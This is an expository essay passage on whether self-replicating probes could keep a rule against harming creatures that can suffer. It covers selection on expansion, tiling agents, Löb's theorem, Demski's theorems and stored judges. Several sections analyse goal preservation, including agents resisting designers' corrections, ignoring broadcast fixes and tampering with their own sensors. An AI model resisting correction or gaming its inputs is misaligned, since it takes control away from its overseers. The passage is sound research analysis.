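
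### Behind the front

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson described the same future for general readers and gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. His argument requires enough generations, enough variation in colonists' personalities, and enough stability in those personalities from parent to child. Selection can favour haste only if hasty parents have hasty descendants, so his argument, like any plan to preserve a moral-status criterion, depends on values being copied reliably between generations.

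He also argues that the race can be prevented only while the home system is still growing quickly, because it can then send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks its rules. Once growth slows, a rule-breaker with a head start can't be caught, because nothing travels faster than light and everyone has the same technology.

Hanson expects competition to have much less influence on settled regions behind the front. The first colonists at an oasis can repel invaders, since an invasion would take more resources than the oasis is worth. The character of a region therefore depends on which frontier colonists left somebody behind, and he thinks selection acts only weakly against leaving a few colonists. A criterion that governed only settled systems might last a long time, but it would come too late to protect creatures whose moon the frontier colonists had already mined.

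Buhler generalises Hanson's argument in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an online essay holding that some values favour expansion more than others, so the civilisations with the most territory will tend to hold those values. Buhler expects this selection to be far stronger among groups within a civilisation than between civilisations. If a civilisation fixes its values before the race to expand begins, however, only selection between civilisations remains. Buhler suggests that the thesis supports the conclusion that the most powerful civilisations don't care much about suffering. If so, selection would remove moral-status criteria based on suffering.

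### What a ten-year survey costs

How quickly selection would remove moral restraint depends on how probes compete. In the running example, a careful probe spends ten years surveying moons before it mines. Suppose careful probes double in number every 1,010 years and careless ones every 1,000, and that both kinds start out equally common. After a million years of unlimited growth, the careless probes have doubled 1,000 times and the careful ones about 990 times, so the careless outnumber the careful by about 950 to one.

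No galaxy could hold that many probes. A thousand doublings would produce a 302-digit number of them, while 37 doublings are enough to put a probe at each of 100 billion stars. After 37,000 years, the careless probes' lead would be only 29%.

Travel restricts growth even more. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that colonists can't keep multiplying exponentially, because each one takes up space and its offspring must travel ever farther to find more. In three dimensions, the number of colonies can grow at most with the cube of time. If a careful and a careless lineage start far apart, each surrounded by empty space, the careless sphere, expanding 1% faster, contains about 3% more stars.

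Two lineages that share a frontier compete more directly, because each star that one takes is closed to the other. Biologists have studied a similar contest in yeast. Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, grew two strains together on a dish, where cells multiply mainly at the colony's outer edge. A faster strain forms a sector that widens as the colony grows. If its speed exceeds the other strain's by a fraction s, and its sector starts when the colony has radius R₀, each side of the sector has turned through an angle of

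√(s(2 + s)) × ln(r / R₀)

by the time the colony reaches radius r. The logarithm makes the takeover slow. The galaxy's disc is far wider than it is thick, so a flat colony is a reasonable rough model of it. The table applies both kinds of growth to a careless lineage that begins 5 light years from home and competes with careful probes for a million years.

| Survey in each generation | Careless lead with unlimited growth | Share of a crowded frontier that the careless gain |
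|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2 × 10²⁷-fold | 99% |
| 10 years | 950-fold | 31% |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 10% |
| 5 weeks | 1.07-fold | 3% |

With a ten-year survey, the careless would completely enclose the careful only when the frontier was more than 20 billion light years from home. The careful would therefore keep part of the frontier all the way across the galaxy, and would keep the stars behind it as long as the first arrivals can defend them. With a 100-year survey, the careless would completely enclose the careful after about 4,700 light years.

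Careful probes fare better in this model than in Hanson's because it gives both strains fixed speeds, whereas his colonists keep looking for new ways to go faster.

### Shulman's reply

The strongest reason Buhler gives for doubting the thesis comes from the researcher Carl Shulman's 2012 reply to Hanson. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to spread. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies they could reach and only then start creating happy lives.

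In support, he argued that a self-replicating probe already has to carry perhaps many exabytes of data, so instructions about what to do after the expansion might add one part in a billion. Engines, fuel and factories weigh far more than the data, so the extra instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, less than the random differences caused by the spacing of stars.

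Selection among probes has a limited time to act, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away and probes can only reach those within several billion light years. In an endless race, even a tiny handicap would be decisive.

Shulman also argued that error-correcting codes let computers resist mutation far better than living things do. He thought the Eudaimonians would have no reason to use up everything, as Hanson's colonists do. They would match the Locusts' use of resources while it still won them new territory, then stop as the reachable universe filled up and extra speed gained them less.

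Hanson replied that this could work for a group that held a large part of the frontier from the start, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

This answer works best for values that can wait. The Eudaimonians lose little by postponing happiness until the race is over, but a probe can't postpone sparing a creature until after it has mined the creature's moon. Storing the criterion takes only 250 bits of a trillion-bit file, less than Shulman allowed. But acting on it delays every generation by ten years, a slowdown 10 billion times larger than his one part in a trillion.

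Better design could reduce that disadvantage. A probe could study its destination during its 500-year flight, or begin building on a barren asteroid while it surveyed the moons. If the net delay fell to five weeks, careless probes would gain about 3% of the frontier in a million years instead of 31%. If inhabited systems were rare, sparing them would hardly slow the frontier, because probes from neighbouring stars could go round them. But life under a moon's ice may be invisible from a distance, so a probe that cut its survey short would miss the creatures that are hardest to detect.

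### Where careless probes come from

Selection can favor less careful probes only if some probes are less careful than others. Hanson assumes "sufficient diversity or mutability of colonist values", so the variation could come from differences among the first colonists or from changes in their descendants. Shulman's point about error correction applies only to changes in descendants.

The supply of careless variants has a large effect even on a crowded frontier. Suppose one copying in a million produces a variant that skips the survey and so moves 1% faster. In Korolev and colleagues' geometry, such a variant spreads sideways by about 0.14 light years for every light year that the frontier advances. It therefore reaches a given star first if it arose anywhere in a narrow cone stretching back from that star towards home. With stars 5 light years apart, a cone 1,800 light years long contains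 one variant on average. By 3,000 light years, after about 600,000 years, around 99% of the frontier would be careless. (Some variants would die out by bad luck, so the real distance would be somewhat longer.)

With five copies of the plans, copying errors would almost never produce a variant that drops the survey, and probes at the frontier would stay careful. Shulman is therefore right about the stored plans. The arms, sensors and software that act on them are less reliable, but many of their faults would give no advantage. A probe with a broken pain detector still spends ten years on its survey, so it is no faster than its neighbours and gains only the few inhabited systems that they leave alone. Selection favours variants that drop the survey, which might come from a damaged planning system or from a probe that redesigns its own schedule to save time.

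If the launch includes both careful and careless lineages, perfect copying can't help, because it preserves the careless ones too. The outcome would then depend mostly on the resources each group starts with. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, analysed a race between two groups of the same species and found that, if each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins by sending faster probes to the same targets. So a careful group could beat a careless one if it had more resources.

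Readers of Buhler's essay also questioned how strong the selection would be. One argued that selection needs many diverse agents competing over a long period, and called the effect between civilisations extremely weak. Another pointed out that if probes can fly at nearly the speed of light, a moderately expansionist civilisation spreads about as fast as a fanatical one. This is true of the time spent in flight, but probes also spend time at each stop, which is when they carry out the survey.

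Vallstrom goes further and argues that evolution often favours cooperation, especially among the well-off, who gain little from taking more. Two foragers who share food survive bad days that would kill either one alone. Probes might likewise benefit from respecting other probes, or civilisations able to return a favour. Grazing animals can't return favours, so this selection pressure would protect a criterion based on reciprocity better than one based on suffering.

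### Fewer generations

Selection and copying errors both act once per generation, so builders could weaken them by using fewer generations. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, propose sending probes directly to distant targets. Builders would take Mercury apart over about 31 years to make a swarm of solar collectors, which would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. If each replicator weighed 30 grams, the launches would use at most six hours of the sun's output. Probes flying at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes at 99% could reach 4.1 billion. On arrival, each probe would repeat the process to reach the stars in its new galaxy.

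Armstrong and Sandberg present this as an answer to Hanson. His colonists make short jumps, so they have many generations to drift towards pure expansion. With direct launches, there might be at most two colonisation steps between the original culture and any of its colonies.

The same method would work inside one galaxy. The builders could launch probes to about 316,000 relay stars, and each relay could launch 316,000 more, enough for 100 billion stars. If one copying in a million ruined the criterion, about two probes in a million would end up without it, compared with about 2% at the end of a line of 20,000 copies. Even Kowald's loss of 5% per generation would leave the last probes at about 90% of their original condition. A lineage that skipped the ten-year survey would gain only 20 years on the way across the galaxy, instead of 200,000. All of this assumes that the last probes stop copying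 themselves.

A probe that flies directly to its destination doesn't need to copy itself along the way, but it must survive a longer flight. Crossing the galaxy takes ten million years at 1% of the speed of light and 125,000 years at 80%. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a payload able to lie inert between stars could probably do so for much longer. Marinko's doubts about ageing in flight count against this, at least for probes built like present spacecraft.

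Competition could also lead builders to add stops again. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches directly at a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to fly there directly, but arrives after 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. Even so, these stops add only a few generations of probes rather than thousands.

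### One authority

Builders could also try to prevent competition altogether by establishing a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including how territory is divided. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach.

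A singleton would struggle to govern probes by sending orders. From halfway across the galaxy, a report and its reply would take 100,000 years, and the frontier would move another 500 light years in that time. Sandberg concludes that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so any ground rules have to be in place before the colonies lose contact. Hanson's account of the competition genie implies the same deadline.

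Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could occupy the territory first with "police probes". These might use none of the resources but would stop anyone else from launching unauthorised expeditions. A single decision-maker could set their programming, which might then be unchangeable. Such probes would remove the advantage of skipping the moral-status survey, since a rival that skipped it could no longer claim the stars it reached first.

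This moves the problem to the police, who would need their own criterion to recognise a violation and would also have to build replacements and keep their sensors working. If they came to interpret "suffer" more narrowly, they might enforce that mistake on every probe they controlled.

### The zoo hypothesis

Astronomers have considered a rule that would have to hold across a galaxy in much the same way. In 1973 John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that aliens exist but deliberately leave Earth alone, perhaps to protect it as a nature reserve. The isolation would last only if everyone in range obeyed, because a single message or spacecraft would end it. Forgan's earlier *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) notes that a dominant culture's rule would have to pass from one civilisation to the next without a break.

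Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, tested how likely that is. He scattered simulated civilisations through a ring between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the galaxy's centre and gave each a date of emergence and a lifetime. A newcomer joined an older civilisation's group if the older civilisation's signal could reach it before it developed its own technology and while both still existed. Otherwise it started a group with its own customs. He ran the simulation 30 times for each setting.

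In Forgan's model, civilisations usually formed several groups. With lifetimes of about 100,000 years and dates of emergence spread over some 100 million years, nearly every civilisation was on its own until there were more than 300. Even with a spread of only a million years, the number of groups levelled off at about three. 500 civilisations formed a single group only if their average lifetime was at least 250,000 years. Forgan concluded that a single galactic club needs civilisations that last well over a million years and emerge close together in time, which he considers unlikely. He could not model what happens when groups meet later, and suspects that a uniform rule would exist only if some groups imposed it on the others.

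A lineage of probes avoids the obstacle that Forgan tested, because each probe inherits the rule instead of having to learn it from strangers. But Forgan also expects customs to change within a group, especially under pressure from its environment, and that could still happen in a lineage. Failure would be less absolute than in a zoo, which one careless group ends, because a careless branch of probes harms only the worlds it reaches.

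Earth's undisturbed state is weak evidence about whether probe lineages are careful or reckless. A careful lineage might have passed by and spared it, and in Hanson's model a reckless one could have rushed past without touching it. If a reckless lineage did pass, Hanson says astronomers should find the resources best suited to rapid growth missing nearby, with garbage or abandoned mines in their place, and should see a wall of new colonies far away, still moving outwards.

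## Tiling agents and whether a machine can trust its successor

A probe that designs its own successor could deliberately drop the survey for living things. The error-correcting codes would then preserve the new plans as faithfully as the old ones. Only the probe's preference for keeping the criterion protects it from deliberate change.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would prefer to keep their current goals. An agent compares possible futures using the goals it has now, and a future in which it pursues other goals will usually look bad by that standard. Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist rewrote the agent to enjoy burning books, it would destroy what it now wants to collect, so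 it will go to great lengths to prevent the rewriting. By the same reasoning, a probe that cares whether creatures suffer would not design a successor that doesn't, even without outside enforcement.

Omohundro called such tendencies drives because they appear unless something explicitly counteracts them, and he allowed for exceptions. A system might discard goals that took up too much storage, though a 250-bit sentence is too short for this to be a concern. A system in a conflict might also gain by changing its goals, for example by becoming vengeful to deter attacks. On a contested frontier, a probe could therefore have reason to drop a rule that limited its retaliation.

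Tomasik leans towards thinking that a whole civilisation would find it hard to preserve its goals. Brains and economies have no separate part that holds their goals, because their behaviour emerges from many competing parts. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks AIs might avoid this problem if their designers kept the values in small, modular, redundantly stored units, though he expects competition to shift values even then. A criterion stored as its own sentence fits Hanson's description better than a neural network that mixes the judgement of suffering with many other skills, which doesn't fit it at all.

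Tomasik also points out that people can edit a computer's goals far more easily than a brain's. Human values share some common core partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly, so AI could speed up drift unless somebody works hard to prevent it. However, he compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course, where a ball may wander for a long time but stays once it falls in. The hole need not be near where the ball started, and Tomasik expects a great deal of drift before any civilisation reaches one. Builders who want their own criterion to last would therefore need the first probe to be able to preserve it from launch.

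### Three ways to judge a changed self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when Omohundro's argument holds. At each step in the paper's model, an agent chooses an action and the policy or goals it will have at the next step. Its goals are expressed as a utility function, which scores what has happened so far from 0 to 1. The agent maximises the sum of these scores, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.

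One of their examples is an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goals, but assumes it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it changes.
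- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present goals, but foresees that a changed self will choose differently.

Suppose a probe scores each step by how well it spares creatures that can suffer, and expects an average of 0.8. It could switch to a function that always returns 1. After that it would mine anywhere, which would earn 0.3 per step by the old function. With γ at 0.9, the totals are:

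| Agent | Value of keeping the criterion | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 3.5 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions. A hedonistic agent always does best by giving itself the highest possible score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best policy will only adopt policies that serve its original goals equally well. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations, so a lineage of realistic probes could redesign almost everything about itself and keep its moral-status criterion. The proof allows the agent to make any modification at any time, and an agent that avoids harmful changes under those conditions would also avoid them if it had fewer options.

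The theorem protects the utility function, but that function takes the agent's observations as input. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports the state of the board. A probe in the same position could keep its criterion unchanged but give its successor detectors that never register pain. Unlike a probe that damages its sensors by mistake, it would have an incentive to do this.

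Discounting raises another problem, which Everitt and colleagues do not discuss. If a probe values each generation 0.1% less than the one before, it gives the 20,000th generation about two billionths of the weight of the first. A realistic probe would accept a successor that took fewer resources to build, even if its judgement was certain to fail near the far side of the galaxy, and it would be following its goals correctly. Kowald's builders, who care mainly about their own lifetimes, might well build such a discount into their probes.

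### Why a parent would want proof

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. A real probe would have to predict this, and the chance of a mistake would grow with each modification. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, argues that an AI which does not prove its changes correct is guaranteed to go wrong over a billion self-modifications, because each one carries its own risk. A line of probes crossing the galaxy would make a billion alterations if each probe altered its software 50,000 times in a generation, or about once a week. If one alteration in a million were harmful, the line would make about 1,000 harmful alterations.

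A parent can't check a successor by predicting everything it will do, because a successor smarter than its parent will sometimes do things the parent would not have thought of. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff named this limit after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under the Vingean principle, a parent must base its trust on general reasoning about how its successor makes decisions, not on predictions of its specific actions. People reason this way when they expect a strong chess program to beat them without knowing which moves it will play.

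In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (June 2013), Yudkowsky announced a paper in which he and Herreshoff tried to make this kind of trust precise. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, each agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of proof, and takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to a goal G. For a probe, G might be "no creature that can suffer loses its home to mining".

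### Löb's theorem

The simplest version fails because of a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns any consistent system T strong enough to do arithmetic and to reason about its own proofs:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a contradiction. The quoted statement then amounts to "T is consistent", so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

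The obstacle to tiling follows in four steps:

1. A parent probe reasons in T and wants to build a successor that also reasons in T.
2. The parent can't foresee the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b leads to G.
3. To approve the successor, the parent has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G", for every b the successor might consider.
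4. By Löb's theorem, T can take that step only if it already proves that every such b leads to G, including digging up an inhabited moon.

A sound system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the parent can't approve a successor that reasons with the same system. The *Tiling Agents* entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, calls this the Löbian obstacle. It applies even when the successor is an exact copy. The builders could let probes copy themselves without proof and require proof only for redesigns, but every redesign would still face the obstacle.

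### A weaker system for each generation

A parent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Suppose T₀ is a base system, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. A probe that reasons in T₁₀₀₀ can accept the proofs of a successor that reasons in T₉₉₉. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₉₉₈, and the lineage descends one level with each redesign.

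In the running example, a lineage that redesigns itself once per generation and starts 1,000 levels above T₀ runs out of levels after a million years, 5,000 light years from home. The last probe, which reasons in T₀, can still prove that its own actions are good, but it can't approve any successor that makes its own decisions.

The builders choose the starting level, so a million years is not a hard limit. A line across the galaxy needs 20,000 levels, or a billion if each probe rewrites its software 50,000 times, and a billion fits in 30 bits. The loss in reasoning power at each step would hardly matter, since the lost axioms concern what other systems prove, and a probe doesn't need them for work such as welding. Builders who want a lineage to end could use the descent as a generation cap, like the shortening tail of memory cells in Ellery's design, but it would only limit probes that still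 required proof.

The deeper objection is that the parent cannot approve a child that uses a system as strong as its own. The same limit applies when the parent rewrites itself. It would keep its goals but not its way of pursuing them, so it lacks the reflective stability that the construction was meant to provide.

### Repairs within logic and probability

A technique called parametric polymorphism avoids the descent. It adds a symbol κ to the system, standing for a whole number the agent does not know. A new axiom lets the agent trust its own system with a small loss: if κ is above zero and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

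This helps when the goal is "no harm for the next κ steps". The successor acts only if it proves that there will be no harm for κ steps from its own time. Its parent can conclude that there will be none for κ − 1 steps from then. The parent's own step adds one, giving the κ steps from the parent's time that it has to prove. Every generation can therefore use the same system.

Since κ could be any number, a person reasoning outside the system can see that the lineage will never do harm. The probes can't conclude this themselves, because each can prove safety only for κ steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede in their abstract that the technical methods avoid the obstacle but "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence are thus only partially addressed". The method also still requires strict proof, and no probe could prove that a moon has no life under its ice.

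Another way around the problem is to use probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proved that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. Their reflection principle says that if the system's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system can therefore determine its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly.

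That imprecision prevents a paradox. Let φ be the statement "the system gives φ a probability below 1". If the probability were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of φ, which is a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 1, which makes φ false. The system cannot detect this, because it can tell only that its probability is very close to 1. The proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way for a real machine to compute it.

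Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a computable method that treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. The agent has to set the prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Over time, the prices become good probability estimates for statements the agent hasn't yet proved, including statements about its own later beliefs. This gives the agent a form of self-trust without certainty, but only in the long run. Early on, a logical inductor can believe almost anything, and the theory doesn't fix a date by which its beliefs become reliable, so a probe that had to approve a successor in year 1,000 could not know whether its beliefs were reliable yet.

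### Demski's theorems

Abram Demski has continued this line of work using probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust between agents at different moments. The earlier agent trusts the later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later agent. A set of properties tiles if this trust holds from each moment to the next.

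Researchers who study tiling agents warn that a desirable property rarely tiles, or passes from a machine to its successors, by itself. The argument that a machine will keep a safety rule relies on its beliefs and its way of making decisions, among other things, so these must tile too. A probe's builders would have to show that its successors will keep both the rule about suffering and whatever made the first probe obey it.

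Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, or UDT. Such an agent takes the action it would have committed to before learning its situation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, an agent that follows an ordinary decision theory keeps the $10. Before the toss, that same agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, so ordinary decision theories do not tile. A UDT agent pays and has no reason to rewrite itself. Probes that followed UDT could therefore have a reason to keep a promise to spare inhabited systems, even on reaching one where breaking it would benefit them.

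In one version of updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses its whole policy at once, including its response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if outcomes depend only on how it behaves. They find the result unsatisfying because no single calculation could cover every case. Builders using this approach would have to decide before launch how the probe should respond to every possible creature.

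In another version, the agent chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press either a green or a red button twice and forgets the first press before making the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red too. An agent that knows it has this weakness may want to modify itself to fix it.

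For this second version, Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, without assuming that it knows in advance what it will do. The proof needs five assumptions, and two of them are particularly hard for a probe to meet:

- A modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and may not force further modifications. Building a successor changes the response to everything.
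- The agent has to know how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move.

They think later work can relax the limit on modifications but not remove it. A learning agent can't find out whether a permanent change was good, because some of the consequences are always still to come. A parent probe is in much the same position, since it stays in its own star system while its successor's encounters may happen millions of years later and thousands of light years away.

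A footnote in the same paper excludes hardware from the properties that have to tile, provided it runs the software faithfully, but the hardware of Kowald's probes does not. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the underlying difficulty. Traditional models of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment, but real agents are made of the same material as their environment and have to reason about themselves as physical objects. A parent could have a sound theorem about its successor's decisions and still introduce hardware faults by assembling it with a worn arm.

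### Errors that average out

An unsigned working paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows how good its best future action will be. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, it never prefers a modification by more than ε. The paper also shows that the average error tends towards zero for an agent that learns from repeated choices.

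A lineage can make serious mistakes even if its average error tends to zero. A lineage that errs at generations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, will have made 15 errors by generation 20,000. That is an average of less than 0.1%, and it tends to zero as the lineage continues. But if one of those errors produced a successor without the criterion, every later probe on that line would inherit the loss. The learning also requires feedback, and a probe that wrongly judges a creature incapable of suffering may never receive any.

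The remaining proofs also need extra conditions. One requires that an agent's choice in one situation carry no information about its choice in another, which is doubtful for a machine that makes both choices with the same software. Another drops that condition but requires the agent to explore, which means trying actions it doesn't currently think best. For a probe that can mine moons, exploring could do the harm that the criterion was meant to prevent.

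This work is still far from engineering. According to *Abram Demski*, a 2026 profile by the research training programme MATS, the main line of research would, if it goes well, produce advice for building AI systems. In a more speculative line, Demski guesses what that advice would be so that others can try it on systems like today's.

### Mistakes that a proof would preserve

Even a perfect tiling theorem would preserve only what the builders had written down. If their formal definition of suffering required nerve-like cells, every probe could prove that its successor will apply it, and the 20,000th generation would still exclude creatures without them. Such a theorem stops drift in the text and in its formal use, but it does not establish that the formal use matches what the builders meant.

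It would also make the mistake harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to change a badly specified goal, because the new goal scores badly by the old one. If the builders found their error 300,000 years after launch and broadcast a better definition, the probes would have good reason to ignore it. The builders could design probes to accept corrections, but those probes would need a way to tell genuine corrections from any that a rival forged.

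Learning can meet the same resistance. If the builders let the criterion itself change as a probe learns more, a realistic probe will prefer to become one that has stopped learning, because it judges the later criterion by the present one. The builders can avoid this by fixing a goal that refers to whatever can actually suffer, and letting evidence change only the probe's beliefs about which creatures those are. The probe would then want to learn, since better beliefs help it pursue the same goal. But somebody would first have to define what the goal refers to in terms a machine can use. One proposed substitute for such a definition is a stored judge that each generation can consult.

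Builders may also doubt the criterion itself. Suppose they are 70% confident that only suffering matters and 30% confident that reasoning matters too. A probe finds a machine that reasons but feels nothing. Dismantling it would gain 10 units of value if only suffering matters, but do 100 units of harm if reasoning matters too. The expected harm is 30, so the probe leaves the machine alone. If later arguments lowered the chance that reasoning matters to 5%, the expected harm would fall to 5 and a descendant would dismantle the machine. Despite their different decisions, both probes would be acting on the builders' uncertainty as the builders might have wished.

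Demski's essay *Coherent Care*, written in preparation for a further tiling theorem, outlines how an agent like this could remain one agent even if its decisions at different times in effect followed different utility functions. Its beliefs about what is worth caring about would change, but all its decisions would be attempts to answer the same moral question. Demski says the idea is not fully worked out. Probes built on it would preserve the question and the original weights but let the answer change.

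It is harder to specify what would count as a good reason to change the answer. A probe can collect evidence about whether a creature suffers, but it is not clear what observation could show whether suffering is what matters. Two branches of a lineage might reason carefully from the same starting point and reach opposite answers. If one concluded that the creatures in its way did not count, the other would have no simple way to tell whether that branch had found a better argument or drifted towards a convenient one.

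## The stored judge in "AGI and Lock-in"

Two branches of a lineage that reached opposite answers could settle their dispute more easily if each still carried a copy of a judge that both trusted. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes such a judge. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They argue that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

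"AGI and Lock-in" argues that a stored mind could answer questions that written records leave open. The writers of the Bible, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone to know what they would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An institution's builders could store an emulation of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had discussed a rule and its edge cases with them at length. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a copy from the stored state, explain the case and ask for a decision.

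The criterion's short text is easy to preserve, but each generation of probes has to work out what suffering is. A stored judge would turn much of this problem of interpretation into one of storage, because it would hold the builders' understanding of the criterion in a form that error-correcting codes can protect. At the error rate assumed for the probe's plans, seven copies with voting would almost certainly carry even a petabyte-sized judge through all 100 billion copyings without a wrong bit.

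### Change that comes from learning

Finnveden and colleagues add a caveat that matters more than any of their remedies. Error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it does not prevent changes that come from running a program correctly, such as those a program undergoes as it learns.

A probe has to learn, because every star system is new. If its goal were stored in a separate unit, as Hanson recommends, learning would not change it. But if its values were mixed up with its habits of thought, as people's seem to be, a probe that learned to handle a new kind of ice might come to care about slightly different things, even if no error occurred.

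Goals that depend on other concepts are especially vulnerable, because if a probe's concept of suffering shifts, it is unclear what happens to a goal that refers to suffering. Finnveden and colleagues relate this to what Peter de Blanc in 2011 called an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces the model of the world that it used to define its goal.

The main remedy in "AGI and Lock-in" is to start each judge from the same stored state. If each generation of probes has a one in 1,000 chance of learning something that makes it misread the criterion, and passes on everything it has learned, only about 14% of lines would still read the criterion correctly after 2,000 generations, and practically none after 20,000. A judge that starts from the stored state might have a higher chance of error in any one case, say 5%, because it has to absorb whatever relevant things have happened since launch.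 But the next judge also starts from the original, so it doesn't inherit the mistake.

The philosopher William MacAskill adopts the idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares it to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution requires. The ghosts would need a long explanation before ruling on a case about the internet, and most of the trouble with a stored judge comes from such explanations.

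### A colony under the ice

Suppose a probe reaches a system 10,000 light years from home, two million years and 2,000 generations after launch. It finds a living mat 40 kilometres across under the ice of a moon it plans to mine. The mat has no nerve cells and is made of billions of small units that stay in place. When shifting ice crushes one edge, a contraction spreads through the whole mat over three days, and for years afterwards the mat grows away from that edge. The builders knew of colony organisms on Earth, such as corals and the Portuguese man o' war, but none that behaves like this. The probe starts a fresh copy of the stored judge and asks it whether the mat can suffer.

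The judge depends on a briefing, and an accurate briefing could lead it to either verdict:

- One account begins with the units. Each is about as complex as a plant cell and reacts to its neighbours in a fixed way. The judge hears about the contraction last, as a long chain of these reactions, and concludes that nothing there can suffer.
- Another begins with the mat as a whole. It includes a recording of the contraction speeded up 10,000 times, so that three days take 26 seconds and the movement looks like a flinch. It adds that the mat will accept damage to reach food when food is scarce. The judge concludes that it probably can suffer.

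Neither account contains a false statement. The probe that writes them may also have drifted over 2,000 generations, so its habits can influence the verdict even though the judge is unchanged. If an ancestor stopped recording very slow signals, the judge would never be told about the contraction. And if the briefing includes earlier systems' verdicts as precedents, mistakes can accumulate again.

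Finnveden and colleagues propose starting several copies of the judge and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and all of them could then discuss the case. They accept that this would reduce the arbitrariness without necessarily removing it, since the first copy to give advice also needs a briefing.

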